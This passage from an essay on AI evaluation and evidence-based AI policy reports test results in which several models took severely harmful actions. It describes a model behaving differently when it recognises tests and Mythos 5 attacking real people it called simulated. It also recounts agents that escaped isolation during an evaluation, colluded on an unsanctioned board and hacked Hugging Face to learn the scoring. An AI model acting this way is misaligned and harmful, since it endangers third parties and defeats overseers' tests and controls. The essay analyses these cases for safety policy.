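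| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | Järviniemi and colleagues: final stage of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The levels in the two columns are far apart, partly because the teams counted different things. Anthropic's exercise also used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither column should be read as a forecast. However, the models rank in nearly the same order in both, and Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in each. This is roughly the pattern one would hope to see if tests are useful as warnings.

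The later Anthropic models look much safer, and the even newer Opus 5.5 never reached the final stage in the institute's scenarios. But the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in its successors. So they wrote that they could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

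Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and gave it more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, so they are open to the same doubt.

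For OpenAI's models, by contrast, the share of runs that reached the final stage rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The results were fabricated, so the 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, partly because Mythos 5 had called real people simulated and attacked them.

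Low rates in weaker models may not be reassuring either. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack, the main reason given in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, which a more capable model might overcome.

On this evidence, it is getting harder to establish that test results carry over to real use as models improve. This doesn't show that the models are getting more dangerous, and the Anthropic results may reflect real progress. But a safer model and a model that is better at recognising tests can produce the same score. Anthropic expects auditing to become more difficult, both for this reason and because models' actions may become too sophisticated to simulate.

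### What each view has to concede

Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution, which those who favour more investment in testing can cite as progress. But the company had never included one before the incidents, and it expects that other gaps remain. More investment also won't remove the conflict between realism and safety. The institute's test was realistic because it used the real internet, which is also how real people became targets. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests, but a capable model may recognise a simulation.

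Narayanan and Kapoor's objection partly fits the incidents, because the behaviour appeared in a specific setting, with safeguards off and a task that was difficult or impossible to complete. But when eight models faced the same 100 scenarios, the share of runs reaching the final stage ranged from 0% to 60%, so much of the difference must come from the models. No malicious user had hidden anything from Mythos 5 either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more persuasive about misuse than about agents that go beyond their instructions.

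Even if tests are useful as warnings, a test that finds no problem is little evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, but its audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of anything this severe. The company had trained two versions of the model, one with some early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

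## The evidence dilemma and what governments did about it

Governments have to make decisions about AI while the evaluation gap remains, because companies keep releasing models and choosing not to regulate them is also a decision. Bengio's 2025 Report describes the resulting evidence dilemma. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if a government waits, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

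The 2025 Report gives academic cheating as an example of such a leap. Cheating with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year, so a school that waited for proof had very little time to respond. The faster a risk emerges, the less a government can rely on reacting to it and the more it gains from preparing. Schools can still change their exams afterwards, but deciding whether to wait for proof is harder when nobody can undo the harm, as with an engineered pandemic.

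Bengio's note on OpenAI's o3 model made the same point with an example only weeks old. On a test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. But there was no public information about what it could do in the real world, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. Bengio wrote that policymakers would often face this problem.

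The interim report already argued against waiting, warning that gaps in AI regulation are very hard to fill "ex-post" because a fix may be outdated by the time it takes effect. It said policymakers had to keep the pace of AI development manageable for public safety. The 2025 edition repeats much of this passage but drops the phrase about pace, and adds that early measures may prove unnecessary. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues go further, warning that governments that act early might entrench ineffective measures or even do harm.

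Rules based on computing power show how an early measure can go out of date. Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computation when it answers a question, and the rules don't count that computation.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

The 2025 Report describes two arrangements that may reduce the dilemma. In the first, a company or government decides in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguard. It still has to wait for the evidence, but it can then act without months of argument about the response. In the second, the developer must provide evidence of safety before releasing a model, so missing evidence delays the release rather than the regulation.

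The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, as the precautionary safeguards of 2025 show. The companies had designed their frameworks to respond to signs of danger, but they adopted the safeguards because they could not rule danger out.

Both arrangements rely on the tests whose weaknesses created the dilemma. A trigger does nothing if the tests miss the capability, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and according to the 2026 Report, there is no established way to check a developer's decision before release. For the most part, companies still choose the threshold, run the tests and judge the results themselves.

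### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models. Several members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. The news site Transformer reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from people who doubted that AI could be catastrophic. It took these calls to imply that governments should leave such risks alone until more was known.

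Seventeen researchers made the most detailed of these calls in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risk. They wanted research into marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They also called for more transparency, reports of harmful incidents and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring of real use.

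Their most useful proposal is a "blueprint" that matches possible developments, such as a specific new capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policies. People who disagree about how likely a large cyberattack is could still agree on what to do if certain signs appeared. The blueprint extends the idea of a trigger from company safeguards to public policy.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that setting too high a standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and companies publish what suits them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, but Microsoft never published a report explaining why. A good record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

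Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They criticise five of the seventeen researchers for not disclosing ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the seventeen were wrong about the standard of evidence.

Casper and colleagues' stronger argument distinguishes two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and *process* regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue the opposite for process rules, because these produce the missing information.

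They list fifteen such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Most require developers to document something. A company has reason not to write down the dangers it finds without a legal duty to do so, since an opposing lawyer could later use the document in court.

One objection is that such rules would lead to stricter ones. *Pitfalls* answers that if they did, it would be because the new information had persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. I find this convincing. The claim that registration has a practically negligible cost is less convincing because Casper and colleagues don't estimate the cost, though it is probably true for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

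Both groups want transparency, monitoring and incident reports, and neither wants governments to rush into strict limits on thin evidence. They disagree about what to require now. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wanted further study of what developers should disclose and to whom, and saw no solid evidence for the computing thresholds in existing policies. Casper and colleagues defend the thresholds as possibly the only workable measure for now. If a threshold only decides who has to register, setting it badly creates some unnecessary paperwork.

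The gap narrowed later, when *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) said that policy must also help to generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts about a risk can be a reason to speed this up. Both groups include contributors to the International AI Safety Report, so the dilemma is partly a disagreement among the report's contributors. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani belonged to the writing group for all three editions, and seven of the seventeen researchers contributed to the 2025 Report.

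A third approach puts less weight on predicting which model will be dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study how AI changes society and what slows it down. They consider AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. They want better evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development and how fast it spreads. They also want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central.

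Resilience avoids part of the dilemma because it doesn't depend on identifying the threat correctly. A hospital with good backups can recover from a ransomware attack whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. But resilience takes time to build, so it is a weaker approach if change comes faster than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

### What the disagreement turns on

A calculation with invented numbers shows why people who agree about a risk can still disagree about policy. Suppose a safeguard costs 10, the harm would cost 200, and there is a 10% chance that the risk is real.

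If the government acts early, it pays for the safeguard whether or not the risk is real. Suppose an early safeguard works 80% of the time. The expected cost is

10 + 10% × 20% × 200 = 14.

If the government waits, it pays for the safeguard only if the risk turns out to be real, but by then the safeguard may work less well. If late action works 20% of the time, the expected cost of waiting is

10% × (10 + 80% × 200) = 17.

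If late action works 70% of the time, the cost is

10% × (10 + 30% × 200) = 7.

Acting early is better in the first case and waiting is better in the second, although the risk is the same. The two policies are equally good when late action works 35% of the time. Someone who expects late action to work only 20% of the time should act early once the probability of the risk exceeds about 8%. Someone who expects it to work 70% of the time should wait unless the probability is above 33%. The dispute is therefore partly about how quickly harm would arrive and how well institutions would respond, and testing a model can't settle either question.

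The calculation also shows why process rules are appealing. Suppose a reporting requirement costs 1 and raises the success rate of late action from 20% to 50%. The expected cost is then 1 + 10% × (10 + 50% × 200) = 12, which is lower than for either acting early or simply waiting. With these numbers, the requirement lowers the expected cost of waiting if it raises the success rate by more than five percentage points.

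These results depend on the early safeguard causing no harm itself. If it also held back useful research worth 5, the loss from early action would be 19, and waiting would be better even in the pessimistic case.

### Hacking as a test case

The three editions show how evidence about AI's cybersecurity risks developed. In May 2024, the interim report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. Models could hack a very insecure website but failed at tasks that required planning over many steps.

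By January 2025, this had begun to change. According to the 2025 Report, OpenAI's o1 found 79% of the vulnerabilities in one test, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. Google's Big Sleep system had helped find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. But no published system had broken into a real network on its own. Without guidance, models also failed at hacking challenges that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

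In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations. One developer had found an attacker using its models to do 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. No one had yet reported an attack that AI carried out entirely on its own. AI systems lost track of what they were doing and could not always recover from simple errors.

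In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

This was 26 months after the interim report. Each edition carefully described what researchers had observed, but the absence of a reported attack did not reliably indicate what would happen in the following year or two. A government that had chosen "an autonomous attack on a real organisation" as its trigger for action would have got its evidence only once the attack had happened. This is the best argument from the hacking record for acting early.

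On the other hand, there were many earlier signs. A government could have set its trigger for action at the case in which AI did most of the work, months before the Hugging Face attack. The attack also doesn't show that any early measure would have worked. OpenAI already had a safety framework, and the agents were being evaluated when they broke out.

Strict limits on hacking ability would also have hindered defenders, who benefit from the same skills. For instance, Google's discovery of a flaw in SQLite led to a repair. A rule about how companies isolate agents during tests would have interfered less with this work, although the right rule is easier to name in hindsight.

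### Government responses

Ministers welcomed the reports in their forewords. In 2024, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, hoped the interim report would spur research and policy. In the 2025 Report, her successor Peter Kyle and the French AI minister Clara Chappaz wrote that nobody would adopt AI without safety. In the 2026 Report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, drew attention to commitments that tie safeguards to test results. He also wanted governments to address gaps in the evidence alongside innovation.

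These forewords are weak evidence of influence because they came from governments that had commissioned the report or were hosting its summits. Researchers have also seen a role for the report in policy. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a summary of the 2025 article by Bommasani and colleagues, calls the report "the starting point" for bringing credible evidence together. The summary suggests that policymakers go further and help experts reach a scientific consensus. By contrast, Ireland's panel member criticized the interim report as too negative.

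None of these reactions committed a government to a policy. The report's disclaimer also separates its contents from Bengio's own views, so measures he supports elsewhere are not the report's recommendations.

The policies that governments adopted are hard to credit to the report. The EU passed its AI Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report. Developers made their commitments at the Seoul summit the week after that report, but some companies already had safety frameworks. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024, before the first full edition came out. In the United States, Donald Trump overturned Joe Biden's executive order on AI after taking office in January 2025, which put a proposed rule on reporting models and computing power in doubt.

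In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their list of fifteen measures. The EU had nine fully in place and five in part. The UK and the US each had only one, a government institute for AI safety. Although the list reflects its authors' preferences, the UK's result is striking because its government had commissioned a review of the evidence on AI but had few legal means of making companies produce such evidence.

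After the veto of SB 1047, California adopted a transparency law, SB 53, which is process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense and close to what Bommasani and colleagues had asked for. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. At least 20 developers had published reports under a separate G7 scheme. Bengio and colleagues consider the new transparency and incident-reporting frameworks too recent to judge.

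Governments now also get advice from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The 2026 Report has a narrower scope partly to complement the panel's broader work.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court may therefore have to consider how much evidence of the danger OpenAI had before July.
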